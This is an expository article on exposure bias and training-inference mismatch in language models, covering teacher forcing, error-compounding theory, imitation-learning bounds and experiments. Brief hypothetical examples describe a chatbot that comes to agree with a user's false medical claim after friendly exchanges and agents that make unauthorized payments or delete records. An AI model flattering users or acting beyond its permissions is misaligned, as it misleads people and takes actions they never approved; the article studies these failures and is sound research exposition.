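# Exposure bias and training-inference mismatch as sources of misaligned behavior

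## How training conditions differ from conditions of use

In machine learning, a training-inference mismatch is any difference between the conditions in which a model learns and those in which it later runs. Inference means running a trained model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have several such mismatches. They learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, but in use they continue text they generated themselves. Developers reward them for single replies, and then people hold long conversations with them or let them operate software. The oldest and most studied of these mismatches is called exposure bias.

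This mismatch matters to AI safety because developers can only see and correct behavior in the situations that training and testing create. In other situations, a model's behavior depends on how its training generalizes. Many failures there are ordinary errors. It is harder to tell whether a mismatch can also produce misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against the intentions of developers or users, such as deceiving, flattering or acting without permission.

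### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training happens in stages, and the author of the prefix changes between stages.

Pretraining comes first. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model pretrained on web documents, code, mathematics, multilingual text and images. At each position, the model sees the real preceding text and learns to give the real next token a higher probability. Even if its best guess is wrong, the next prediction starts from the real text. Williams and Zipser (1989) called this practice teacher forcing in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. In the passage reprinted in Machine Learning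 Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they describe it as replacing the network's own output with the teacher's signal in later computation, and say it was already in frequent use. Meta changed the target for the first 95% of pretraining, when Muse Glimmer learned to match the probabilities of a larger model, Muse Spark, but the prefixes still came from the collected documents.

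Supervised fine-tuning then turns a predictor of web text into a model that answers requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They gathered about 13,000 prompts, some from users of a trial interface and some from contractors, and had contractors write good replies. The model learned to predict those replies token by token, again with teacher forcing. In 2026, a stronger model often writes the example replies. Meta, for example, collected rollouts (complete runs on a task) from Muse Spark and kept those whose reward passed a threshold. The model in training then learns from prefixes written by a different model.

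In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model writes the replies it is trained on. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict which reply they would prefer. InstructGPT then wrote its own replies to some 31,000 prompts, and training made high-scoring replies more probable. Within a reply, the model was now continuing its own words, but everything before the reply still came from somebody else. Ouyang and colleagues call the set-up a "bandit environment", in which the model answers a customer's prompt, receives a score and the episode ends before any user can write back. Training that scores one reply at a time, without regard to how the conversation goes on, is called single-turn training.

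Newer pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks, which trains the model to act as an agent, taking many steps toward a goal and using tools whose results feed into its next step. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the model acts, receives feedback from the environment and acts again, with a reward that depends on the final outcome or on steps along the way. The prefix now contains the task-setter's words, the model's own earlier actions and the output of the tools. According to *GLM-5* (2026), that model's developers built many execution environments to obtain good example runs for fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general conduct. Companies differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic's public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, says that the model was pretrained on large, diverse datasets and then went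 through substantial post-training, meaning all the later stages.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by who or what produced the training histories. Off-policy data come from another source, such as contractors, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. On-policy data come from the model in its current state. The source of the data affects which situations the model encounters in training. Off-policy examples can show a model behavior that it would not yet produce unaided, but they may fail to correct an error that arises only in situations created by the model's own actions.

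### One wrong word

Let x stand for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the reference reply. Teacher forcing minimizes

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability and the sum runs over all T positions. A reference token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows as that probability falls. In use there is no reference, and the model builds its reply by the rule

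ŷₜ ~ p( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁)

The hats mark the model's own tokens, and the sign ~ means the program draws the next token at random according to p. Some programs take the most probable token instead. Both lines use the same function p, but with a different history to the right of the bar.

Suppose a model is translating a French harbor notice, and the reference translation begins "The ferry leaves at noon." After "The ferry", the model gives "arrives" a probability of 0.5 and "leaves" 0.3. In training, the loss at the third word is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, which pushes the weights toward "leaves". The model then predicts the fourth word from the reference prefix, "The ferry leaves". In use, the program outputs "arrives", which becomes part of the prefix. The model may well continue with "at noon", producing a fluent but wrong sentence. Suppose the next French sentence tells passengers to board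 by 11:30. The model now has to translate it with a French source and an English prefix that contradict each other, a combination that does not occur in teacher forcing on correct translations. It may translate the sentence faithfully, or it may change the meaning to fit the first sentence and tell people to come to the pier and meet the boat.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes how an early mistake becomes part of the model's input and can lead it into states it never encountered in training, where further mistakes are likely. Its remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Later that year, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the discrepancy exposure bias, because the model is exposed only to the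 training data and never to its own predictions. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) still uses this definition, applying it to search systems that look up documents in several steps, each building on the last.

Statisticians call this general pattern covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the fine-tuning of current models this way. The correct translation of the boarding instruction is the same whether or not the model translated the previous sentence correctly, but an error in that sentence changes the prefix the model has to work from.

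### Three gaps

The two formulas above differ in whether the preceding text comes from a reference or from the model itself. This gap appears whenever a reply is longer than a few words. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe for six and the model lists ingredients for four, the cooking times and shopping list will be based on the wrong quantities. On-policy training narrows the gap. Meta used on-policy distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) writes the text and a larger one (the teacher) supplies target probabilities at every token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that this method resolved the shift between training and use. However, it moves part of the mismatch to the teacher, which must now judge text unlike its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that the teacher's predictions drift further from those it makes on its own text as the passage grows.

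A second gap arises when a model trained on single scored replies is used for conversations or tool use, which involve a chain of replies. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats each new input as a draw from a distribution that depends on the history so far and the model's latest reply, and judges the model by the sum of its results over all turns. For example, when a user wants help with a trip, a rater comparing two isolated replies may prefer a complete itinerary to a question about the budget, even though the question could avoid several rounds of correction. With tools, the reply also changes something outside the conversation. If an assistant books the wrong hotel, it has spent somebody's money, and the confirmation page becomes its next input.

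The third gap is between fixed tests and the live environments where models are used. It determines how much developers know when they release a model. Li and colleagues call a test static when its transcripts or targets are fixed in advance, so that the model's answer cannot alter what comes next. They put the family of tests around MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, largely in this class. A static test of an email assistant, for example, might supply twenty invented messages and check how the assistant files them. In a real mailbox, new mail keeps arriving, some of it from strangers who want something, and a deleted message may be impossible to recover.

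The mix of requests can also differ between training and use. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are common in public language datasets because they are easy to grade, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also fine-tuned InstructGPT's base model on FLAN, a large collection of these public datasets. On customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time.

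Engineers also use "training-inference mismatch" in a much narrower sense, for a numerical difference that arises in reinforcement learning. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

### Exposure bias and error propagation

Exposure bias is a property of how a model is trained, but writers often confuse it with the error propagation it is supposed to cause. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016) contrasts this training problem with label bias, which comes from the structure of the model itself. Error propagation is a symptom in the output, and it can have other causes or fail to appear even when exposure bias is present.

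In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested the standard explanation, accumulated error, for why translations into English, German and Chinese tended to be worse in their second half. They ran each trained model twice on the same sentences, once using its own output as the preceding words and once using the reference translation. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. From English to Chinese, using the reference raised the score for the first half of the sentence from 7.41 to 9.11 and for the second half from 5.91 to 8.55. The larger gain in the second half indicates error propagation. But the second half still scored lower than the first when the preceding words contained none of the model's own mistakes, so accumulated error doesn't fully explain the gap.

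If accumulated error were the main cause of the quality gap between the two halves of a sentence, models that wrote from right to left should have done worse on the left half, which they wrote last. They did better on it. In Japanese, the right half was better whichever direction the model wrote in. Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar, since English tends to put the more predictable part of a sentence first and Japanese tends to put it last. They conclude that error propagation exists but that earlier work had overstated it. Their own figures may also overstate the effect of exposure bias, because a reference history is correct as well as similar to the training data. Even a model with no exposure bias would do better when given the correct preceding words.

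Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questions whether exposure bias is a separate problem. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the true words before it. Teacher forcing therefore follows from the goal of making the reference texts as probable as possible, since that goal requires conditioning on reference histories. A model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under this method. If it matched the true distribution of text perfectly, its output would look like reference text, and strange prefixes would be no more common in use than in the data. What people call exposure bias must then be a lack of generalization, in which the model handles the finite sample it saw but does poorly on histories just outside it. In Schmidt's view, the proposed remedies work as regularization, which keeps a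 model from fitting its sample too closely.

*S$^2$LMR* (2026) reports a result that fits this reading. Its retriever picks passages out of a long document in steps, and each pick affects the next. At the document length used in training, exact-match scores were within 0.04 of each other whether the retriever was trained on correct earlier picks or on its own predicted picks. Training on predicted picks matches the conditions of use more closely, but that version's score fell faster on longer documents. The right passage stood out so clearly that small flaws in the history rarely changed the choice, so the predicted picks mainly added noise. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* takes the opposite view, arguing that ordinary fine-tuning cannot close the gap between training and use.

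The disagreement is about how well a given model continues from its own prefixes, which is an empirical question. Schmidt's argument also applies only to text the model writes itself. A user's tenth message or an error from a booking site comes from outside, and a model that fit single exchanges perfectly might still respond badly to either.

### Gap, reward or ability

Suppose a chatbot corrects a false claim about a medicine in a user's first message, but agrees with the same claim after ten friendly exchanges. Its developers wanted it to correct the claim both times. If training covered only first messages, and the agreement disappears once training also covers long conversations, then the difference between training and use caused the misaligned behavior.

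Unlike a mismatch, a badly chosen reward causes failures even when the conditions of training and use are the same. If raters liked agreement, a chatbot trained on their ratings would flatter users from the first message. Ranzato and colleagues distinguished the two problems in 2015, objecting both to the unfamiliar inputs models faced in use and to a training loss that scored single words when evaluators scored whole texts. In an example closer to safety, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when training InstructGPT, even for potentially harmful requests, but asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A model that complied with a harmful request was doing what its training had favored, under the same conditions as in training. The team also penalized the model for straying too far from its fine-tuned version, because a model can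 learn to score well with the reward model without producing answers people like.

A model's lack of ability can also cause problems when the conditions of training and use match. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, a student model with 4 billion parameters was much less confident than its far larger teachers when both continued the teachers' own text, even though the student had trained on exactly that text. Its difficulty there has to do with what a small model can learn, and changing the preceding text would not fix it.

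Some cases involve both a gap in the inputs and a gap in the reward. Single-turn training, for example, restricts the inputs to opening messages and leaves later turns out of the reward, so an experiment that trains on whole conversations usually changes both at once. The test for every study in the following sections is therefore whether the behavior changes when the experimenter changes only the input gap. The experimenter can keep the weights fixed and swap the history, as Wu and colleagues did, or keep the test fixed and change the training data, with the reward and the amount of training held equal. Studies should also control for length, since a long conversation is harder to follow whoever wrote it. A conversation of the same length with the model's mistakes corrected can separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of length.

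## What theory predicts about accumulating errors

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun put forward the simplest argument that a language model's errors must accumulate. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reprints his wording. If any one token has probability e of taking the text outside the tree of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Likewise, if each step of a task is right with probability p and the model never repairs an error, t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. At p = 0.999, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but a task of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time.

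LeCun concluded that training can shrink e but cannot remove the decay, and that fixing it would require abandoning token-by-token generation. He extended this conclusion beyond accuracy at a New York University seminar covered in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, where he said that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

The same formula can support optimism. Setting pᵗ equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task a model can manage at that rate:

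t = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, a model with p = 0.99 can complete 69 steps, compared with 693 at p = 0.999 and about 6,930 at p = 0.9999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that a gain too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task a model completes. Like LeCun's, their derivation assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects itself. They say neither assumption holds in practice.

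### Independence and recovery

The first assumption is independence. For any process, the probability of a flawless run is the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₜ), where eₖ is the chance of an error at step k when every earlier step was right. This product decays exponentially only if eₖ stays roughly constant, which it doesn't have to do in text. Suppose a 100-token answer contains five real decisions, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and the other 95 tokens follow almost automatically. The answer is then right about 95% of the time, compared with 37% if every token had a 1% chance of error.

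Errors may also cluster in hard tasks. If a model never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step tasks. On the other hand, error rates can climb during a run. Sinha and colleagues measured one such effect, self-conditioning, in which earlier errors in a model's context make it more likely to err again. Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it cannot change the chance of a flawless run, but it makes further errors more likely in the other runs.

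In a 2024 interview, LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). The interviewer, Lex Fridman, questioned the other assumption, that a model never recovers from an error, by asking whether the training data might pull it back toward the truth. Suppose a model leaves the right track with probability e at each step and, once off it, returns with probability r at each step. In the long run it is on track a fraction r / (e + r) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is about 95%, whether after 100 steps or 10,000. With r = 0, the chance of being on track after t steps falls as (1 − e)ᵗ, as LeCun said.

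A defender of the argument could reply that a text the model later corrects never left the tree of correct answers, because a correct ending was still within reach. That is fair, but it makes e the rate of mistakes the model will never repair, which is much lower than its overall mistake rate and cannot be measured with a next-token test. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes a similar point about systems that pair a model with a verifier, a program that checks its output. The algebra is correct, but it is an open question whether errors in the systems people run are unrecoverable and independent. The answer will differ between tasks, since a model can correct a wrong sum in a draft but an agent cannot unsend an email to the wrong client.

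### The cost of leaving the expert's path

LeCun's formula gives the probability that a run contains no mistakes. Older work from robotics on imitation learning measures how much damage follows a first mistake. Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's actions from recordings, such as a driver's steering. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token prediction is a special case in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the reference text.

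Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that treating imitation as ordinary supervised learning gives a guarantee that worsens with the square of the task's length. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Writing J for total expected cost, the bound is

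J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The loss grows with the square of the task length T because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to spoil. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's path, and after its first error gets everything wrong. A first error at step t spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The sum of these losses, each weighted by ε, is εT(T + 1)/2, or about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner loses about 5 steps on average. If it could recover from every mistake immediately, it would lose εT = 0.1 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the loss without recovery almost fourfold, to about 19 steps. The growth must eventually slow, because the learner can't lose more than T steps.

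The theorem's bound is εT², twice this sum, because ε is an average over the whole task. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, so the learner goes wrong there with probability εT and then incurs a loss on all T steps, for an expected loss of εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is therefore tight, meaning that some problems do produce quadratic losses. They also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. For small ε, this is also about εT²/2.

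All this harm comes from situations that ε does not cover. A driver who stays in the lane supplies no film of a car with two wheels on the grass, so a learner can have a tiny ε and still have no idea how to steer back. Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations it gets itself into. It can reach such a rate if the expert labels those situations with the right action, as in their training method DAgger. The bound is

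J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a series of hybrid drivers. The first is the expert throughout, the next lets the learner take one step before the expert takes over, the next lets it take two, and so on until the learner drives the whole way. Each added learner step differs from the expert's choice with average probability ε, and when it does, it adds at most u to the total cost. Over T steps, this adds up to at most uTε.

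The bound now grows linearly with the length of the task, provided that u does not grow with T. If an expert can bring the car back within three steps, u is about 3, and with the numbers above the expected loss is at most 0.3 steps. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Labels on the learner's own situations teach it how to recover, which helps little when even the expert could not recover. For the same reason, such labels would help a software agent more with a misnamed file than with a deleted database.

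### Fitting whole sequences

These bounds hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra asked what happens if the number of demonstrations is fixed instead. They asked because most imitation learning still copies from recordings, although the theory favored consulting the expert throughout training.

Their result, which Rohatgi and colleagues restate, concerns the log loss used in teacher forcing, which in effect fits the model to whole sequences. The theorem measures the remaining misfit by the squared Hellinger distance,

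D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

where the sum runs over every possible complete sequence y, and P(y) and Q(y) are its probabilities under the model and under the source of the reference texts. The value is 0 if the two agree completely and 2 if they never produce the same sequence. Suppose training selects the best-fitting of M candidate models on n reference sequences, and one candidate is exactly right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

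D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

Sequence length does not appear in the bound. For any score between 0 and 1 on complete outputs, the model's average is at most D below the source's. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 reference sequences, D is at most about 0.018, whether outputs are ten tokens long or ten thousand. The bound adds a rate of convergence to Schmidt's point that a model with a perfect fit would have no exposure bias.

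Length can still matter in two ways. The score covers the whole output, so if each of T steps can earn a point, the possible loss is T times D. The number of candidates can also grow with length, as it does for a model with separate weights at each position. A transformer, the design behind current language models, avoids this growth by using the same weights at every position.

More importantly, D itself can grow with length because it compares whole sequences. If the predictions at each position are off by a small squared distance d², regardless of what came before, D² is roughly T times d². With d² = 0.0001, D² is about 0.01 for 100 tokens and 0.1 for 1,000. The theorem avoids this growth because longer reference texts also contain more tokens to learn from, which lowers d². Ross and Bagnell hold the error per step constant, so the two results do not conflict. Which result better describes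 a real model depends on whether its error per token falls as developers train it on longer texts.

The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which is implausible for a language model trained on the internet or a small model trained to copy a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues drop this assumption and ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one in its class, given unlimited data. They show that with the ordinary log loss, the trained model's D² can exceed the best achievable value by a factor proportional to sequence length. If the best model has a D² of 0.0001, the trained model's D² can be near 0.1 on sequences of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants.

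Changing the loss does not remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that chooses the model's predictions one position at a time, knowing the source's behavior only up to that position. They prove that for every such method there is a source on which the factor grows at least in proportion to length. This covers every loss that adds up separate penalties for each token, and even some methods that train on situations the learner itself produces. A statistical procedure called the ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant by comparing candidates on complete sequences, so the data contain enough information to avoid this growth. But the procedure requires solving a min-max problem over pairs of models, which is impractical at scale. For one simple family of models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better if a standard cryptographic assumption holds,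 though a factor growing with, say, the square root of length remains possible.

It is hard to tell how much this matters for a real chatbot. The general theorem describes a worst case, and its models, unlike transformers, have separate weights at each position. The best model in that construction has a D² of only 2^−T, which is about one in a million at 20 tokens and still tiny when multiplied by 20. The log-loss example allows larger misfits, but the amplification disappears if the best model is close to the source in χ²-divergence, a stricter measure that heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something the source produces. So a model that is slightly wrong everywhere may be safer than one that wrongly rules out a few things.

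A learner that cannot copy everything will make mistakes, some more harmful than others. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues for interactive training because a learner cannot tell from recordings alone which of its unavoidable mistakes will be most harmful, but can find out by acting and seeing the results.

### A guess treated as evidence

An expert may also know something that the recordings don't show. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model trained on them will then draw false conclusions from its own behavior, and that more data will not help.

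The argument starts with an expert who acts on a fact hidden from the model. Each of the expert's recorded actions is therefore evidence about that fact, and a model has to use this evidence to predict the recordings well. In use, the model chooses the actions without access to the fact, and its actions enter the prefix in the same form as the expert's did. If it keeps predicting as it learned to, it will treat its own guesses as evidence about the fact, as if the expert had made them.

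Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Over many recordings the prize is in each box half the time. For a model watching the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

which is correct. Now the model has to choose. It has learned that the expert opens each box half the time, so it picks one at random, say box 1. "Opens box 1" is now part of the history, and the model applies the rule above. Before it has looked inside, it is certain of finding the prize. Had it picked box 2, it would be just as certain about box 2. The right calculation uses the fact that a random pick lands on box 1 half the time wherever the prize is:

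P(prize in 1 | model opens 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

In causal inference terms, the model's own action is an intervention. The action's result carries information about what caused the expert to act, but the action itself does not.

Evidence from the world does not always correct the delusion. In a second example, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When a model trained on this expert pulls a lever, the pull itself multiplies the odds it assigns to that machine being the best, compared with any other, by six. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third of that, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

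Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds. In the first, the model played machine 3 in every round but one and won five times. In the second, it settled mostly on machine 2. It found the best machine only in the third. In three other runs, which treated past actions as interventions, the model tried more machines and came to favor the best one each time. Three runs of each kind illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it occurs.

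In text, the hidden fact is whatever the writer knew. Suppose a model writing a biography has to give a year of birth it does not know. In its training data, a year in a biography usually meant that the author had looked it up, so after guessing "1871" the model may confidently calculate ages and school dates from it. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps insisting on cheeseburgers after the customer has twice explained that the menu has tacos. Fine-tuning on written examples does not obviously remove the problem. A chat format marks which turns belong to the assistant, but a contractor or a stronger model wrote those turns in training, and may have known things that the model being trained does not.

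If covariate shift were the only problem, a learner that copied the expert perfectly in every recorded situation would gain little more from DAgger's labels. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias caused by a hidden fact persists however capable the model is and however much data it has. The 2024 theorem doesn't rule out this bias, because it assumes that a given action has the same effect whoever takes it. That assumption fails here, since the expert who opens a box always finds the prize, while the model finds it half the time. An expert who knows the fact can correct the bias by labeling the situations that the model's own actions lead to. Recordings alone cannot correct it in general, because they never show what the expert would have done after the model's guess.

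The effect shrinks when the hidden fact is easy to infer from what the model observes. If the model could see inside the boxes, there would be no delusion. Similarly, a model with the relevant document in its context has to guess much less than one writing from memory. Reinforcement learning may also help, because a model scored on what follows its own guesses has some chance to learn how unreliable they are. The paper does not test this on language models.

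### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can go wrong even when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light alone. On the road, the light stays off until the program brakes, so a program that relies on the light doesn't brake. A program trained with the dashboard masked has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

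To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and video games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol in the picture. In Pong, that network predicted held-out expert moves better than the other but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed altogether. The experiment changes only the learner's input, so neither a bad reward nor a lack of ability explains the difference.

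They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game GTA V. A program given a record of its own past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, covering a distance of 145 against 269 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Accuracy on recorded driving would therefore have been a misleading way to choose between the two programs.

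Imitators are especially prone to relying on past actions, because an expert usually keeps doing what they were just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which an imitator learns to repeat its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases in robotics, including a car that stays stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually did, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift driven by feedback, not to the imitator mistaking what caused the expert's actions. The 2026 paper regards the problem as unsolved under either explanation, because each case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy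 is to ask the expert what to do while the imitator is in use, which is expensive.

A conversational model could learn a similar habit. In a training transcript, an assistant that agreed with the user in one turn usually agrees in the next, because the same facts supported both answers. A model might learn to follow its previous answer and give too little weight to the facts. In deployment, one mistaken agreement would then lead to another. The driving results make this plausible but don't show how strongly a large language model, trained on far more varied data, relies on its previous answers.

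### Unknown sizes and unknown harms

Estimating the size of any of these effects from theory requires measurements. The quadratic and linear bounds take ε and u as given, and for a chatbot nobody knows u, which is how much one bad sentence harms the rest of a conversation. Whether 10,000 steps are hopeless or routine depends on the recovery rate r, which varies with the model and the task. The strength of a self-delusion depends on how much the writers of the training data knew that the model cannot infer.

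The formulas also don't distinguish harmful errors from ones that are merely wrong. Ross and Bagnell's bound caps the penalty for any departure from the expert at 1 per step, whether the learner misspells a name or deletes a customer's records. Because error is measured against the expert, a departure may even be an improvement if the expert was careless, and a perfect copy of a deceptive writer would have no error.

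Theory can limit how often a model produces outputs that its source never does. By definition, their total probability cannot exceed D², which is about one output in 3,000 in the example with 100,000 reference sequences. That would be reassuring for spelling mistakes, but not for unauthorized payments by an agent that handles a million requests a day. The limit also holds only under the theorem's assumptions, including that one candidate model is exactly right. Cohen (2021) proposes a more cautious imitator for settings that never reset, where one mistake can lead to completely different events. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator for help. The guarantee concerns events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, so it covers a disaster only if the demonstrator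 would almost certainly have avoided it.

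## Experiments on how models react to their own mistakes

By 2019, researchers had proposed more than a dozen alternatives to teacher forcing, mostly to eliminate exposure bias. Teacher forcing remained the standard method, and in several comparisons, models trained with the alternatives generated text that was no better or even worse. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked how much harm exposure bias was doing.

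### Recovery or accumulation

In one experiment, researchers trained language models on Wikipedia articles and gave them the first 20 words of an article they had not seen. The text after those words came from the real article, from the model itself, from the article with its words shuffled, or from randomly chosen words. The model then continued the text. If errors accumulate, the continuation should be much worse after the model's own text than after the real article, and the difference should grow with the length of that text.

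The difference was tiny and did not grow with longer contexts. On BLEU and similar scores, human text gave an advantage of about 1% or less at every context length from 20 to 60 words. Crowd workers rated the quality of 20-word continuations on a scale from 0 to 5. The continuations averaged 3.61 after 60 words of human text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own. Ratings of how well the continuation fit its context differed by about 3%, which He and colleagues expected because the model's own text was a poorer context to fit.

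Shuffled text reduced output quality more. BLEU scores were 6–10% higher after the real article than after its shuffled version, but this gap shrank as the model generated more text. For example, after a jumbled passage about an air force officer named Headlam, the model produced a sensible sentence about a wing commander replacing him in October 1942. He et al. called this ability self-recovery.

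Their scores are not very sensitive to truth, however. In another sample, the model continued its own text by writing that Headlam flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers" just after the war. A fluent invention like this can score well, so the experiment is better evidence about whether bad prose leads to worse prose than about whether one false statement leads to another.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, replied with a measure taken from the imitation-learning theory of Ross and Bagnell. They used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and compared its predictions with those of a reference model, a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Let ε be the average disagreement per token when the preceding text is human, and R(l) the total disagreement over l tokens when GPT-2 wrote the preceding text itself. The share of extra error is

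excess = (R(l) − lε) / (lε)

If errors don't accumulate, R(l) equals lε and the excess is zero. Over 20,000 prompts, with continuations of up to 512 tokens, R(l) grew almost with the square of the length. The excess was 61% when the program always chose the most probable token and 39% when it sampled from the model's probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token also made GPT-2 repeat itself, in one case looping on a sentence about the breaking of a naval blockade on 23 December.

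Differences in text length, sampling and measurement help reconcile the two results. Arora and colleagues followed texts several times as long as those in the earlier study by He and colleagues, and found that the excess grew roughly in proportion to length. At that rate, an excess of 39% over 512 tokens would be about 5% over the first 60, which is close to the small gaps in the earlier study. That study also mostly used plain sampling, which avoids the worst loops. Its measures of disagreement between probabilities have a fixed maximum, whereas a few very bad predictions can dominate the unbounded measure that Arora and colleagues used.

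Neither study isolates the effect of teacher forcing. The reference model in the second study had also learned by teacher forcing, so its predictions on strange text may not be a reliable standard. The excess error also changed with the method of choosing tokens while the weights stayed the same, so training cannot be the whole cause. More random sampling lowered the excess to 25%. The more lasting finding is that perplexity, the usual measure of next-token prediction, correlated almost perfectly with error on human text (0.9997) but only weakly with error per token on the model's own text (0.40).

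He et al. had trained and tested their models on the same kind of text. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English translation models on medical texts, then tested them on medical texts and four other kinds, including film subtitles and the Koran. Some translations were hallucinations, meaning fluent sentences unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated a verse that warns against listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations of medical texts and 33–35% of translations of the other texts.

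To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probability the model gave to the correct translation with the probability it gave to an unrelated medical sentence. On unfamiliar texts, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability for the first few words, then gave the two about the same probability. By that point it was relying on the words already written and hardly at all on the German, so it did not use the German to correct a bad opening.

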